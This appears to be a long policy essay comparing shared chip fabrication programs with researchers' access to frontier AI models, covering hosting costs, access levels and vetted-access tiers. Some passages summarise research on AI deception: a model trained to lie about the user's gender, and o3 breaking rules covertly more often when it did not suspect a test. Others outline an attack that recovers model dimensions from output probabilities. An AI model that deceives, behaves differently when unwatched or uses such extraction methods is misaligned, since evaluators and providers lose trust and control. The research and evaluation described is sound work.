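The cost of hosting a model is the nearest equivalent to the cost of a mask set. A processor reads the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and one read can serve many requests at once. A nearly idle server therefore costs its owner almost as much as a busy one. If a server costs $100 an hour, each useful hour costs $1,000 when the server does useful work 10% of the time and $125 when it does so 80% of the time. The formula is the same as for a wafer, with idle time in place of unsold area, but users of a hosted model don't have to wait for a run to close.

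An ordinary API study adds little to hosting costs, because the company already runs the model for its customers. A study of an unreleased model, or of a version without safeguards, may need a separate copy. A study of the model's internals may also need one if the commercial system has no way to return them. When processors are scarce, the company also gives up other uses of that hardware.

### One loaded model, many experiments

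The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) shows how researchers can share access to a model's internals. It keeps large models with published weights loaded on its servers and lets researchers experiment on them remotely. Northeastern University leads the project with a $9 million NSF grant announced in 2024.

The right to download a model is not much use to a group without the hardware to run it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which NDIF has hosted, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they occupy 810 gigabytes. Processors in research clusters commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group would need at least eleven of them just to load the model.

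Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a Python library. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain layer of a model stores the fact that Paris is in France. The researcher writes a short program that gives the model a prompt, names the layer, and specifies which activations to save or replace. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF's server, which runs the prompt through the model, makes the requested changes at that layer, and returns the saved values. The changes affect only that request and leave the weights in memory unchanged, so the next user can run a different experiment on the same copy of the model.

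NDIF shares the cost of hosting models much as MOSIS shared the cost of masks, and each experiment adds only the cost of its own computing. Because anyone can download the models it hosts, NDIF avoids the work a frontier company would face in protecting secrets and negotiating the terms of each study.

Fine-tuning is harder to share because its purpose is to change the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021, avoids this problem by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. A block of weights W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 8,192 rows and, say, 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together B and A contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

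A provider can therefore keep one copy of the base model in memory and attach a different adapter for each user. Ying Sheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that their S-LoRA system could serve thousands of adapters from a single processor. Thinking Machines Lab applied the same idea to training in its Tinker service, which opened in October 2025 and runs many customers' fine-tuning jobs on shared hardware. Customers still pay for the computation their own training uses, and an experiment that changes all the weights needs its own copy of the model.

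A company with the technology can still choose not to offer the service. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, even though it could share base models in this way.

### When every study needs its own contract

Sharing a hosted model does not reduce the cost of negotiating and supervising each engagement. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping a research copy of a model running for the length of a study costs $40,000, computing for each study costs $5,000, and staff and lawyers' time for each engagement costs $100,000. A single study then costs $145,000, of which $100,000 is for the engagement.

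If 20 studies share the copy, each one's share of hosting falls from $40,000 to $2,000. Its total cost falls only 26%, to $107,000, because the studies don't share the more expensive item.

Suppose instead that the company pays $200,000 once for a standard agreement with fixed security rules and a fixed review procedure. Each of the 20 studies then costs $10,000 for its share of the agreement, plus $3,000 to check and set up that study.

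| Cost per study, with 20 studies | A separate copy for each study | One shared copy |
|---|---|---|
| A separate negotiation for each study | $145,000 | $107,000 |
| A standard agreement | $58,000 | $20,000 |

The standard agreement saves $87,000 per study and the shared copy saves $38,000. With both, a study costs $20,000, which a modest research grant could cover. These figures are illustrative. Hosting could be the bigger cost for a very large model, and computing could be the largest cost in a long fine-tuning study.

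The agreement saves money only if at least three studies use it. With two, each would bear $100,000 of the drafting cost and save nothing. The studies also have to be similar enough to fit the same terms. Twenty groups that want to read activations from the same model might manage with one contract, but an evaluator who works inside the company for three months would probably need a separate one.

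MOSIS is better known for saving designers money on masks, but it also saved them the work of dealing with factories. Olive, for example, never had to negotiate with one about her sonar chip. Otherwise, a designer could have paid $3,000 for a share of a wafer and spent time worth far more than that arranging to get it. An AI program that copied only the shared hardware would miss much of what kept costs low for MOSIS users.

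### Credits, grants and public computing

Most current financial help for AI research goes toward computing. In 2025 OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 of API credit, and Anthropic had a similar program for safety and alignment researchers. At the current price of Fable 5.2, $1,000 buys 25 million output tokens. That is plenty for a small test of how a model answers questions, but a billion-token experiment would take 40 such grants.

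A credit costs the company less than its face value, because the face value includes profit as well as the cost of computing. Credits are therefore a cheap way to help many small projects. But they buy the ordinary product, so researchers face the same safeguards as other customers and, like them, can't see the model's internals.

Philanthropists can pay for larger studies. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical AI safety research, and its grants could cover API and computing costs. But a grant does not oblige any company to sell access. If a company will not offer access to activations, the researcher has to spend the money on an open-weight model or on ordinary API use. Paying evaluators who work inside companies raises separate questions about independence.

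The public program most similar to MOSIS is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and private partners. Researchers apply for time on government supercomputers, cloud credits or access to models. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot has been far smaller and has relied heavily on donated resources. In 2025 NSF began planning a longer-term program by inviting bids to run an operations center, with up to $35 million in funding over five years.

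The planned center's budget would be at most $7 million a year, similar to what MOSIS spent on salaries and overhead in 1987–88 (about $2.2 million, or some $5.5 million in today's money). But MOSIS had another $6.7 million that year to buy fabrication, and it could choose among suppliers. For frontier models, NAIRR has depended on what companies decide to give. At the launch, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, and Anthropic offered API access to ten researchers working on climate change.

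Both contributions consisted of ordinary use of the companies' products. A researcher who needs access to a model's internals gains little from more credits, because the main obstacles are getting the provider's consent and covering the cost of arranging the engagement. A funder following MOSIS's example could offer to pay for a standard agreement, a shared research copy of the model and the staff to run it, and let researchers use their grants for the remaining computing.

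## What the user may see, and for how long

A standard agreement for AI research would have to specify which parts of a model a researcher may see, and for how long. Foundries have dealt with the same problem for decades. A chip designer needs to know what a process can make, but the foundry wants to protect the temperatures, chemicals, timings and machine settings behind each step. Foundries therefore describe what the process produces and keep the steps secret.

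### Design rules in lambda

The design rules Conway developed at PARC could suit many production lines because she stated them as ratios instead of lengths. Every minimum width or gap was a multiple of one unit, lambda (λ), and each process had its own value of lambda.

MOSIS kept this system for decades and issued a version for CMOS, the standard type of chip circuitry (MOSIS, 2002). The designer drew in lambda and chose a process, and MOSIS converted the drawing into the dimensions and layers the foundry needed.

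For example, MOSIS's *SCMOS Layout Rules* set a minimum width of 2λ for a line of polysilicon, the material that forms a transistor's gate. On AMI's 1.5-micron process, λ was 0.80 microns, so the narrowest line was 1.6 microns. On TSMC's 0.18-micron process, λ was 0.09 microns, so the narrowest line was 0.18 microns.

The system worked less well as transistors shrank, because some dimensions shrank more slowly than others. The original rules required a gap of 2λ between polysilicon lines. For the smallest processes MOSIS raised this to 3λ, or 0.27 microns at TSMC. If the process needed that gap and MOSIS had kept the 2λ rule, λ would have had to be 0.135 microns, making the narrowest line 0.27 microns wide, 50% wider than necessary. The revision avoided this, but an older design might need changes to meet the new rules.

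Scalable rules also helped to protect the foundry. *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* explains that they worked only because they were conservative and did not reveal how far the manufacturer could push its process. As a result, designers' chips were larger. MOSIS recommended the foundry's own rules to anyone who needed to use every bit of silicon or planned a very large production run.

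### Inside a design kit

Design rules specify which shapes a designer may draw, but not how the resulting circuit will behave. A process design kit (PDK) adds that information, along with files that let design software apply the rules automatically. SkyWater's open kit and a teaching kit described in SiliconCompiler's *Pre-Defined PDKs* have typical contents.

| Part of the kit | What the designer learns | What the foundry can keep secret |
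|---|---|---|
| Design rules | The smallest permitted widths and gaps | How its machines print them |
| Device models | How much current a transistor carries at given voltages | The materials and steps that produce this behavior |
| Cell libraries | The size, connections and speed of ready-made circuits | The layout inside each circuit |
| Checking files | Whether a layout breaks a rule or differs from the intended circuit | Why the process has that limit |

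A cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as a logic gate or one bit of storage. A foundry or library company may have spent years making its cells compact, so it often gives universities only an outline of each one. The outline shows the cell's borders, its connection points and the areas where other wires may not pass. A separate file gives the cell's delay and power use. The designer's software can place thousands of these outlines and wire them together without any information about the circuits inside. Before making the masks, the foundry or the intermediary replaces each outline with the full layout.

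*NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (Guthaus, Batten and colleagues, 2023) includes this "foundry cell insertion" among the skills that a national design center should teach. But the designer cannot inspect the finished layout and has to trust the foundry's final check.

Two automatic checks find most mistakes in a layout. A design rule check measures the shapes and lists every line that is too narrow or gap that is too small. A layout-versus-schematic check works out which circuit the shapes would form and compares it with the circuit the designer intended. A layout can pass the first check and fail the second, for instance if all the widths are legal but two wires touch that should be separate. The early MOSIS service left both checks to designers. A modern kit includes the files for both, so a student can run them without asking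 the foundry.

Kits are not easy to use, however. Guthaus and colleagues report that a kit for an advanced process can exceed a terabyte, take specialists days to install and need several updates a year. Many foundries also withhold the full kit until a team commits to making a chip, although the team may need the kit to decide whether the process suits its project.

### Measuring the finished wafer

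The kit specifies how the process should behave, and test structures show whether a particular run behaved that way. These structures are simple patterns that the foundry or the intermediary adds to the wafer, such as a single transistor, a long chain of contacts or a strip of metal.

A strip can show whether a layer has the right electrical resistance. The strip's resistance is R = Rs × L / W, where L is its length, W its width and Rs the layer's sheet resistance. Suppose a strip 200 microns long and 2 microns wide has a resistance of 2,500 ohms. Its length is 100 times its width, so the sheet resistance is 25 ohms. If the specification allows 20 to 30 ohms, the layer passes.

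The measurement helps settle who is responsible for a failure without revealing how the foundry deposited the layer. If the test structures fail, the foundry has to explain the run. If they pass and every copy of a chip fails in the same way, the designer should suspect the design. The test is not conclusive, since the wafers with swapped layers at MOSIS passed every electrical test.

### Open kits and shared wafers

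Most PDKs are confidential, but a few are public. According to VLSI-DA (2024), Google persuaded SkyWater to publish the kit for its 130-nanometer process, starting in 2020, and then paid for eight shared runs that were free and open to anyone. Each run had room for 40 projects, which the organizers chose by lottery. Google and SkyWater's *SkyWater SKY130 PDK's documentation* calls the release an experimental preview. It says the kit should be usable for test chips but doesn't guarantee this, and it warns against commercial production.

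SkyWater opened an old process, which probably made the decision easier. Old processes are still useful: Guthaus and colleagues found that processes of 40 nanometers and above accounted for nearly three quarters of bookings at Europractice and MOSIS. Open kits for newer processes are often imitations. The teaching kit ASAP7 represents a 7-nanometer process realistically enough for students to practice on, but no foundry can make the resulting designs. Researchers who want to use an open kit and have their chips made therefore usually have to work with an old process.

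The American standards agency NIST used SkyWater's process to give researchers more than a kit. *NIST's The Nanotechnology Xccelerator* describes a wafer with 30 different circuits by 14 lead researchers at ten institutions. The wafer is for researchers who invent new memory devices or sensors and want to build them on top of working electronics. Ordinary shared runs give them loose chips, which are hard to process further. NIST's wafers have only four of the process's five metal layers and leave metal contacts exposed, so a university laboratory can add its own materials.

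Open licensing made it easier to pass such wafers between institutions. But some of the circuits came from proprietary design tools, and the software company Cadence had to give permission to share them. NIST announced the program in September 2022, and SkyWater accepted the design for production in early 2024.

### Three levels of access to a model

No AI company supplies anything as standardized as a PDK. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition.

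One framework divides access into three parts. Model access covers what a researcher can do with the model. Model information covers what the company discloses about training data, deployment settings, internal tests and safeguards. The third part is the time allowed for the evaluation. The framework combines these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

| Level | What the researcher gets | What it makes possible | What it exposes |
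|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, raw chains of thought, snapshots from training, versions without safeguards; basic information | Measuring capabilities and finding obvious weaknesses | Harmful answers and the model's written reasoning |
| AL2 | Output probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning on the researcher's own data, safety-filter responses; more detail on internal tests | Measuring rare behavior, bringing out hidden abilities, testing safeguards | Clues to the model's design and ways around its safeguards |
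| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning toward a goal the researcher defines, full use of safety filters; detailed data and test records | Studying and altering the model's internal processing, checking the company's claims | Information that could help someone rebuild parts of the model or copy its training |

The difference between AL1 and AL2 can be large even for a simple measurement. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand attempts. A researcher who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once, because 1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95. A researcher who sees output probabilities can read the probability of 0.001 after a single request. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because the model could word the same dangerous content in many ways.

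AL1 and AL2 call for at least 20 business days of access, and AL3 for more. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier companies, which had already offered most of its parts at some point. They knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026. Their assessment relies on public information, so it may miss confidential arrangements, and it predates METR's employee-level access at Anthropic.

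Researchers had asked for much of this in 2023. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* by Bucknall and Trager examined 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 used only models that the researchers' own organizations had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did so, while ten used open models and five used an API. Nearly three quarters of the papers on alignment involved fine-tuning. Seven interviewees, all at universities, said access strongly affected which projects they pursued.

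Some of their complaints were about information. One author published an explanation of a model's behavior, assuming that the company had trained it with human feedback, but later learned from several sources that it had not, which made the explanation irrelevant. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" with output probabilities, flexible fine-tuning, clear information about each model, families of related models, and versions that stay available after newer ones appear. AL2 covers the first two fairly well, but the levels do not guarantee that a model will remain available.

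### Testing a lie detector on a closed model

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, illustrates what each level would mean in practice. It tested four methods of detecting when a language model lies, meaning that it makes a false statement it believes to be false. All the models tested had published weights. A researcher repeating the study on a closed model could do more of it at each successive level.

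AL1 would be enough for a test of prompted lying. Cooney and colleagues asked models trivia questions and told them either to lie or to be honest, using only questions each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. A second model then read the conversation, including the chain of thought, and rated how likely the first was to have lied. An ordinary customer often couldn't run this test on a closed model, because the company hides the raw chain of thought.

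A model that lies on request may differ from one that learned to lie in training, which is the more worrying case. AL2 would let the researcher create the second kind by fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it used feminine forms such as *allée*. When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender, although its chain of thought contradicted this. The translation is evidence that the model had a belief that affected other tasks, and had not just learned to repeat a false denial.

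AL2 would also allow a second detector, which uses output probabilities. After a possible lie, the researcher asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and records how strongly the model favors "yes" over "no" each time. A simple classifier learns which pattern of 50 numbers tends to follow a lie.

The other two detectors need AL3 because they use probes, which are small classifiers that detect a pattern in a model's activations. One is trained on true and false statements. Cooney and colleagues developed the other, which examines the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?"

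The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed. Guessing scores 0.50. On prompted lies, the probability method and the first probe both scored 0.85, and the new probe scored 0.81. On models trained to lie, their scores fell to 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 respectively. The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, but partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the chain of thought revealed the model's belief.

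These results do not show that deeper access produces a reliable lie detector. The best method needed only AL1, and the better probe was still wrong about a third of the time. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship program also found that specially trained detectors barely beat ordinary models with a suitable prompt when tested on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

Researchers need access to frontier models' activations to find out whether probes work on them. Across 31 open models, all four detectors did better on prompted lies as the models became more capable. But Wang and colleagues, in a study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, had found that probes worked poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. Only tests on more closed models can show whether Haiku is an exception.

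A stronger argument for deep access is that some models recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages where the model speculated that it was in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. AL1 lets an evaluator read this reasoning but not edit it.

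Reading what a model writes may not be enough. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the model's writing showed signs that it suspected a test in 0.8% of cases, while its activations showed such signs in 6.5%. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Even so, these experiments are good evidence that tests of a model's outputs alone can make it look safer than it is.

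### How much deeper access leaks

Companies have a real reason to be cautious, since even output probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. In the last step of a language model, a list of d numbers, the hidden state h, passes through a table of weights W to give a score for each of V possible tokens:

scores = W × h

V may be around 100,000 while d is only a few thousand. Every list of V scores is a combination of the same d columns of W, so an outsider who collects more than d lists can find d by calculating how many independent directions they contain. Output probabilities give nearly the same result, because their logarithms are the original scores with every score in a list shifted by the same amount.

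Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method in 2024 on commercial models whose APIs revealed only a few probabilities at a time. For less than $20, they recovered the hidden dimensions of two small OpenAI models (1,024 and 2,048) and the complete final layer of each, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity in how to write it. This was a small part of each model, and OpenAI changed its API in response. Still, the attack showed that a company cannot judge a signal's risk just by whether it contains weights.

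An interface can reduce the leak by doing the calculation on the company's servers, much as a foundry fills in an outline cell. *NNsight and NDIF (2024)* describes how NDIF already runs researchers' calculations remotely. NDIF can also return activations because its models are public. A company could run a similar system but return only the result, so that the researcher never sees the activations.

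Bucknall and Trager noted that a researcher can train a probe without viewing the activations. In the lie-detector study, the researcher could submit labeled conversations to the server, which could train the probe and return one score per conversation. If each activation vector contains 8,192 numbers, a test on 5,000 conversations would return 5,000 scores instead of at least 41 million activation values.

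Even if each answer is restricted to one score, a user could still recover the activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a chosen weight and adds the results, so someone who applied 8,192 suitably different probes to the same conversation could calculate every activation from the scores. The company would therefore have to limit the number of scores, round them or choose the probes' weights itself.

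*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that would provide such signals without revealing the weights, combined with secure hardware and controls on everything that leaves the system. It is the closest existing proposal to a PDK.

An interface of this kind addresses most of the concern about stolen weights, but other secrets can still leak. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model might discover a training set that removes its safeguards, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of each user's actions. These measures take staff time, and some of the privacy technology is still slow on large models. They make the risk of deeper access manageable for a small number of trusted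 groups, but that doesn't mean such access would be safe for every API customer.

### A kit needs a specification

A better interface would still not give AI researchers the equivalent of a PDK. A PDK describes a process that the foundry already understands well enough to make promises about. The foundry can state how much current a transistor will carry and then test whether it does. No AI company can list everything its model will do. Some companies publish a model specification, but it describes the behavior they want, and evaluators are often trying to find out whether the model behaves that way.

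The interface can have a precise specification even if the model does not. A company could promise that a request for layer 40 will return the same type of data in the same format, and it could document the version, the available settings and the limits on use. Such promises would help researchers write tools that work across companies, much as lambda helped designers work across foundries. Researchers would still have to work out what the activations in layer 40 mean, and the same layer number may correspond to different processing in another company's model.

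Test structures have a similar limitation as an analogy for AI evaluations. A transistor in a test structure behaves like others made nearby, so measuring it gives useful information about them. An AI model may behave differently in a test than in use, as the experiment on o3 showed. Passing an evaluation is therefore weaker evidence about a model than passing an electrical test is about a wafer.

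### Production runs and evaluation windows

Chip designers have to wait for a run, and organizers sometimes overbook or cancel one. But a designer who misses a run can usually join a later one on the same process. In 2002 MOSIS offered processes from 1.5 microns down to 0.18 microns, and Europractice still sells runs on TSMC's 65-nanometer process about 20 years after its introduction. Processes do eventually disappear, as when MOSIS dropped the 0.6-micron process that many university courses had used. Design methods can last even longer. *TinyFlow Design Rules Manual (v0.3)* (Tiwari, 2026) adapts the 2002 MOSIS rules for a course at Cornell.

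External evaluators usually get one short window before a model's release. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although elsewhere they give the period as one week. Both are far below the 20 business days in the EU Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google said that the longest continuous access to Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three weeks and at most five, or roughly 15 to 25 business days. Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had exceeded 20 days, but Google may have. Many companies do not publish these figures, as miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, so the full range is hard to establish.

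A week is enough to run existing tests, but seldom enough to design new ones or repeat those that fail. Usage limits further reduce how much a researcher can do in that time. Google's evaluators had limits too, though higher ones than ordinary customers. In the lie-detector study, the probability method asks 50 follow-up questions about each of roughly 5,000 conversations, or about 250,000 requests. At a hypothetical limit of one request per second, those requests would take almost three days of continuous use, not counting time to train the detector or correct mistakes.

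A drawback of longer windows before release is that the company may still be changing the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside evaluators have tested early checkpoints (saved versions from before the release) since GPT-4. An evaluator who spends 20 days on an early checkpoint may write a thorough report on a model that differs from the one the public gets. A company could reduce the problem by giving evaluators a few days with the final version to repeat the most important tests, and by keeping research access open after release. Access after release wouldn't delay the launch, but any findings would come too late to prevent it.

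### Repeating a result

A chip's designer keeps the finished chip after the project ends, and can measure it again or send a copy to another laboratory. A researcher who studied a closed model keeps only the recorded results, and may lose access to the model at short notice. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' warning that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that about a hundred papers had used. After protests it kept Codex available to researchers. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which makes later access possible but does not guarantee it to outsiders.

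The lie-detector study shows why repetition matters. An earlier group had reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold for calling an answer a lie. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. They could repeat the work because the code was public and anyone could download the model. If the first group had used a closed model during a one-week window, another team might have noticed the faulty code but could not have measured its effect without the original activations or renewed access.

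To repeat a study on a closed model, a second team would need the exact version of the model, the same level of access, and the first team's prompts, code, settings and labels. It would also need any fine-tuned versions, or the training data and methods to recreate them. The company would have to keep all this available long enough for the first team to publish and the second to find funding, which could take a year or more.

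The second team would also need to know that the company had not changed the model in the meantime. A fixed set of reference prompts could serve as a test structure. The first team would record the output probabilities for each prompt, and the second would check that it got the same values. Different hardware can change these values slightly, so the company and the researchers would have to agree on a tolerance beforehand, as a foundry and its customers do for electrical resistance.

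## Who is admitted, and on what tier

A second team can repeat a study only if the provider admits that team. For decades, chip programs have admitted applicants mainly according to their type of institution, who is paying and which fabrication process they want. AI companies also consider how much harm an applicant could do to other people, which foundries seldom had to consider.

### How chip programs sort users

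Teachers need many cheap chips and can manage with an old process. Academic researchers need fewer chips, but they sometimes need a process new enough to compare their ideas with industry's. Government contractors usually get access through the agency that funds them, and companies pay the commercial rate.

*A Report on Semiconductor Foundry Access by US Academics*, by Basu, Brunvand and colleagues, lists the programs that existed at the time of the NSF's December 2020 meeting. The table shows some of them.

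| Program | Newest process | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| MOSIS | 12 nm | Anyone who paid |
| DARPA, with Intel | 22 nm | Participants in certain DARPA programs |
| Texas Analog Center of Excellence | 65 nm | Members of the center |
| Google, with SkyWater | 130 nm | Anyone with an open-source design, free |
| TSRI (Taiwan's national chip research institute) | 16 nm, from TSMC | Taiwanese universities, at a discount |

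MOSIS sold the most advanced process in the table to anyone, but few academics could afford it. Academics who got advanced processes for free mostly got them through Defense Department programs or a personal relationship with a foundry. Basu and colleagues add that sponsors usually tied this access to a project that interested them, which made it hard to explore ideas that nobody had asked for.

The teaching tier has shrunk. MOSIS made free chips for university classes for decades, in later years funding them from its commercial profits, but Guthaus and colleagues report that the free chips ended in 2020. By 2022, courses at Cornell, Yale, Stanford and UC Santa Cruz were using cheap runs on SkyWater's 130 nm process. Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had industry subsidies for TSMC's 28 nm process, and other courses made no chips.

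Europractice sorts users first by type of institution. Universities and public research institutes pay an annual fee and get design software at a large discount, on condition that they use it only for teaching and noncommercial research. Companies can buy space on the same fabrication runs, but not on academic terms. A doctoral student who founds a start-up based on a thesis chip therefore has to buy commercial licenses. Member institutions must also sign a separate confidentiality agreement with each foundry to get its design kits.

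TSMC also sorts by purpose. Its University FinFET Program, which opened in 2023, is named for the fin-shaped transistors in processes of about 16 nm and below. The program offers teachers a 16 nm design kit with course materials, and researchers space on 16 nm and 7 nm manufacturing runs. Classes can practice on the kit without TSMC making any wafers, so the company can share it widely. Research projects take up wafer space and need fuller information about the process, so TSMC has more reason to be selective.

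Before that program, an American teacher who wanted a modern TSMC process needed good connections. Only four of the more than 500 students in Carnegie Mellon's 2019 graduating class had taken a chip design course. In 2020 the university started a course in which students designed real 28 nm chips. An industry sponsor paid for the chips, and the university got TSMC's kit through "one-off connections". The course had 19 students in its first year and 30, its maximum, in its second, with a waiting list. Basu and colleagues attribute much of this interest to the chance to make and test a real chip, though the university had redesigned the rest of the curriculum at the same time.

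### Signatures and passports

The university, not just the professor, usually has to sign a foundry's nondisclosure agreement, and it becomes responsible for what its staff and students do with the foundry's files. Basu and colleagues report that negotiations take months or even years, and that some of the requirements are hard to meet on a campus open to all students. Guthaus and colleagues found that universities often refuse to sign, because of terms on liability, export control and who owns the resulting inventions.

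Basu and colleagues recommend that an improved MOSIS provide a common legal framework, which would spare each university from negotiating alone. MOSIS was already using another partial solution, in which designers work with the kit on remote computers. This makes it easier to control who sees the files, but somebody has to pay for the computers.

A researcher's nationality can limit access even after the university has signed. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department's control list puts TSMC's 28 nm process, which was almost a decade old in 2020, in category 3E991, one of the milder categories. People of most nationalities need no license for it. But a university that accepts the files has to track who can see them, and Basu and colleagues say many universities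 cannot accept 3E991 information on campus. If one member of a research group comes from an embargoed country, the group has to leave that person out, apply for a license or choose another process.

### Who goes without advanced chips

The NSF's December 2020 meeting brought together 51 people from universities, companies, government and research institutes for one afternoon, and 19 of them also gave written input. They concluded that only select groups of American academics had access to advanced processes, and even those groups were two generations behind the state of the art. Most researchers were at least three generations behind. Some had to abandon ideas for lack of access, and researchers in other countries sometimes reinvented them.

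These are the judgments of informed people, but the meeting did not survey researchers. Many participants also worked for organizations that might benefit from the meeting's recommendations, which included a national prototyping facility that one estimate put at $1.6 billion over four years.

Guthaus and colleagues drew on a wider group, with more than 70 people attending a public online workshop in October 2021 and 33 registering for a smaller meeting in May 2022. They counted about 30 university design projects at 22 nm and 16 nm in five years. They also reported that only professors with special industry connections could get the design files for advanced processes.

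The report also says that results from antiquated processes are generally not publishable. This is probably too strong for chip research as a whole, since older processes made up most of the bookings in the same report. Many sensors and analog circuits gain little from smaller transistors. Exclusion from advanced processes matters most to people who design processors and AI chips, whose designs have to compete on speed and power use.

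Khan's *Federal Investments in Semiconductor Fabs Should Include Researcher Access* compares, by country, the fabrication processes used in more than ten years of academic papers in the IEEE *Journal of Solid-State Circuits*, a leading chip design journal. American academics published the most papers, but academics in China, South Korea and Taiwan used advanced processes in a larger share of theirs. Over the period, a growing share of all the papers relied on commercial processes.

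Publications are better evidence than opinions, but they are indirect. American academics may choose more topics that suit older processes, and abandoned projects don't appear in journals. A country with many papers can also have a low share of advanced work and still produce more of it in total. Even so, Khan's result fits what the two NSF groups reported, and choice of topic alone can't easily explain it when the countries ahead include Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC and Samsung are based. Khan proposed requiring companies that accepted part of the $39 billion in federal incentives for new fabs to offer researchers free or cheap runs every quarter, on advanced processes as well as old ones.

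### Tiers of access to AI models

Outside AI researchers have easier access to recent technology than academic chip designers do. Most academics cannot use a recent chip process, but anyone with a credit card can use Fable 5.2, which differs from the restricted Mythos 5.2 only in its safeguards. For models already on sale, the higher tiers therefore mostly offer a less restricted version of what the public has.

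Research credits change only the price of access. Anthropic's AI for Science program, which began in May 2025, gives academic and nonprofit researchers free use of its standard models for topics it considers high priority. Anthropic later added 10,000 one-year subscriptions, with standard ones free and larger ones at $15 a month (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). In October, it named 20 partners for the program (*AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions*, 2026).

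Vetted access removes some safeguards for people who can show a legitimate need. OpenAI's version for security work is called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). It later gave approved users a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards for finding bugs and studying malware. For biology, OpenAI admits select institutions with service agreements to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* after reviewing their biosafety and security controls.

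Anthropic at first chose who could use its strongest cyber model, Mythos Preview, through a program called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent two months lobbying for access, and that more than 200 companies and governments had it by early June. In October, Anthropic opened a formal application process with three tiers. It announced the process in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and set out the rules in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

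| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
| Applicants | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

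An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe their security work. The AppSec Santa writer, an early applicant under the older version of the program, had a request blocked in the morning and got approval that afternoon.

Red Team Access has much stricter requirements. A security testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with security certifications and supply evidence of recent work. Every applicant must attest to measures such as background checks and organization-controlled devices. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organization for Specialized Access.

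Even after approving users, Anthropic keeps their data by default so that it can look for misuse. It bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that destroy data on a large scale. Users may work on their own organization's systems but need a second approval to serve customers.

A few evaluators negotiate access individually, with no public application form or list of criteria. For testing before release, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. Such arrangements can lapse, as when Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of the early tests of Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

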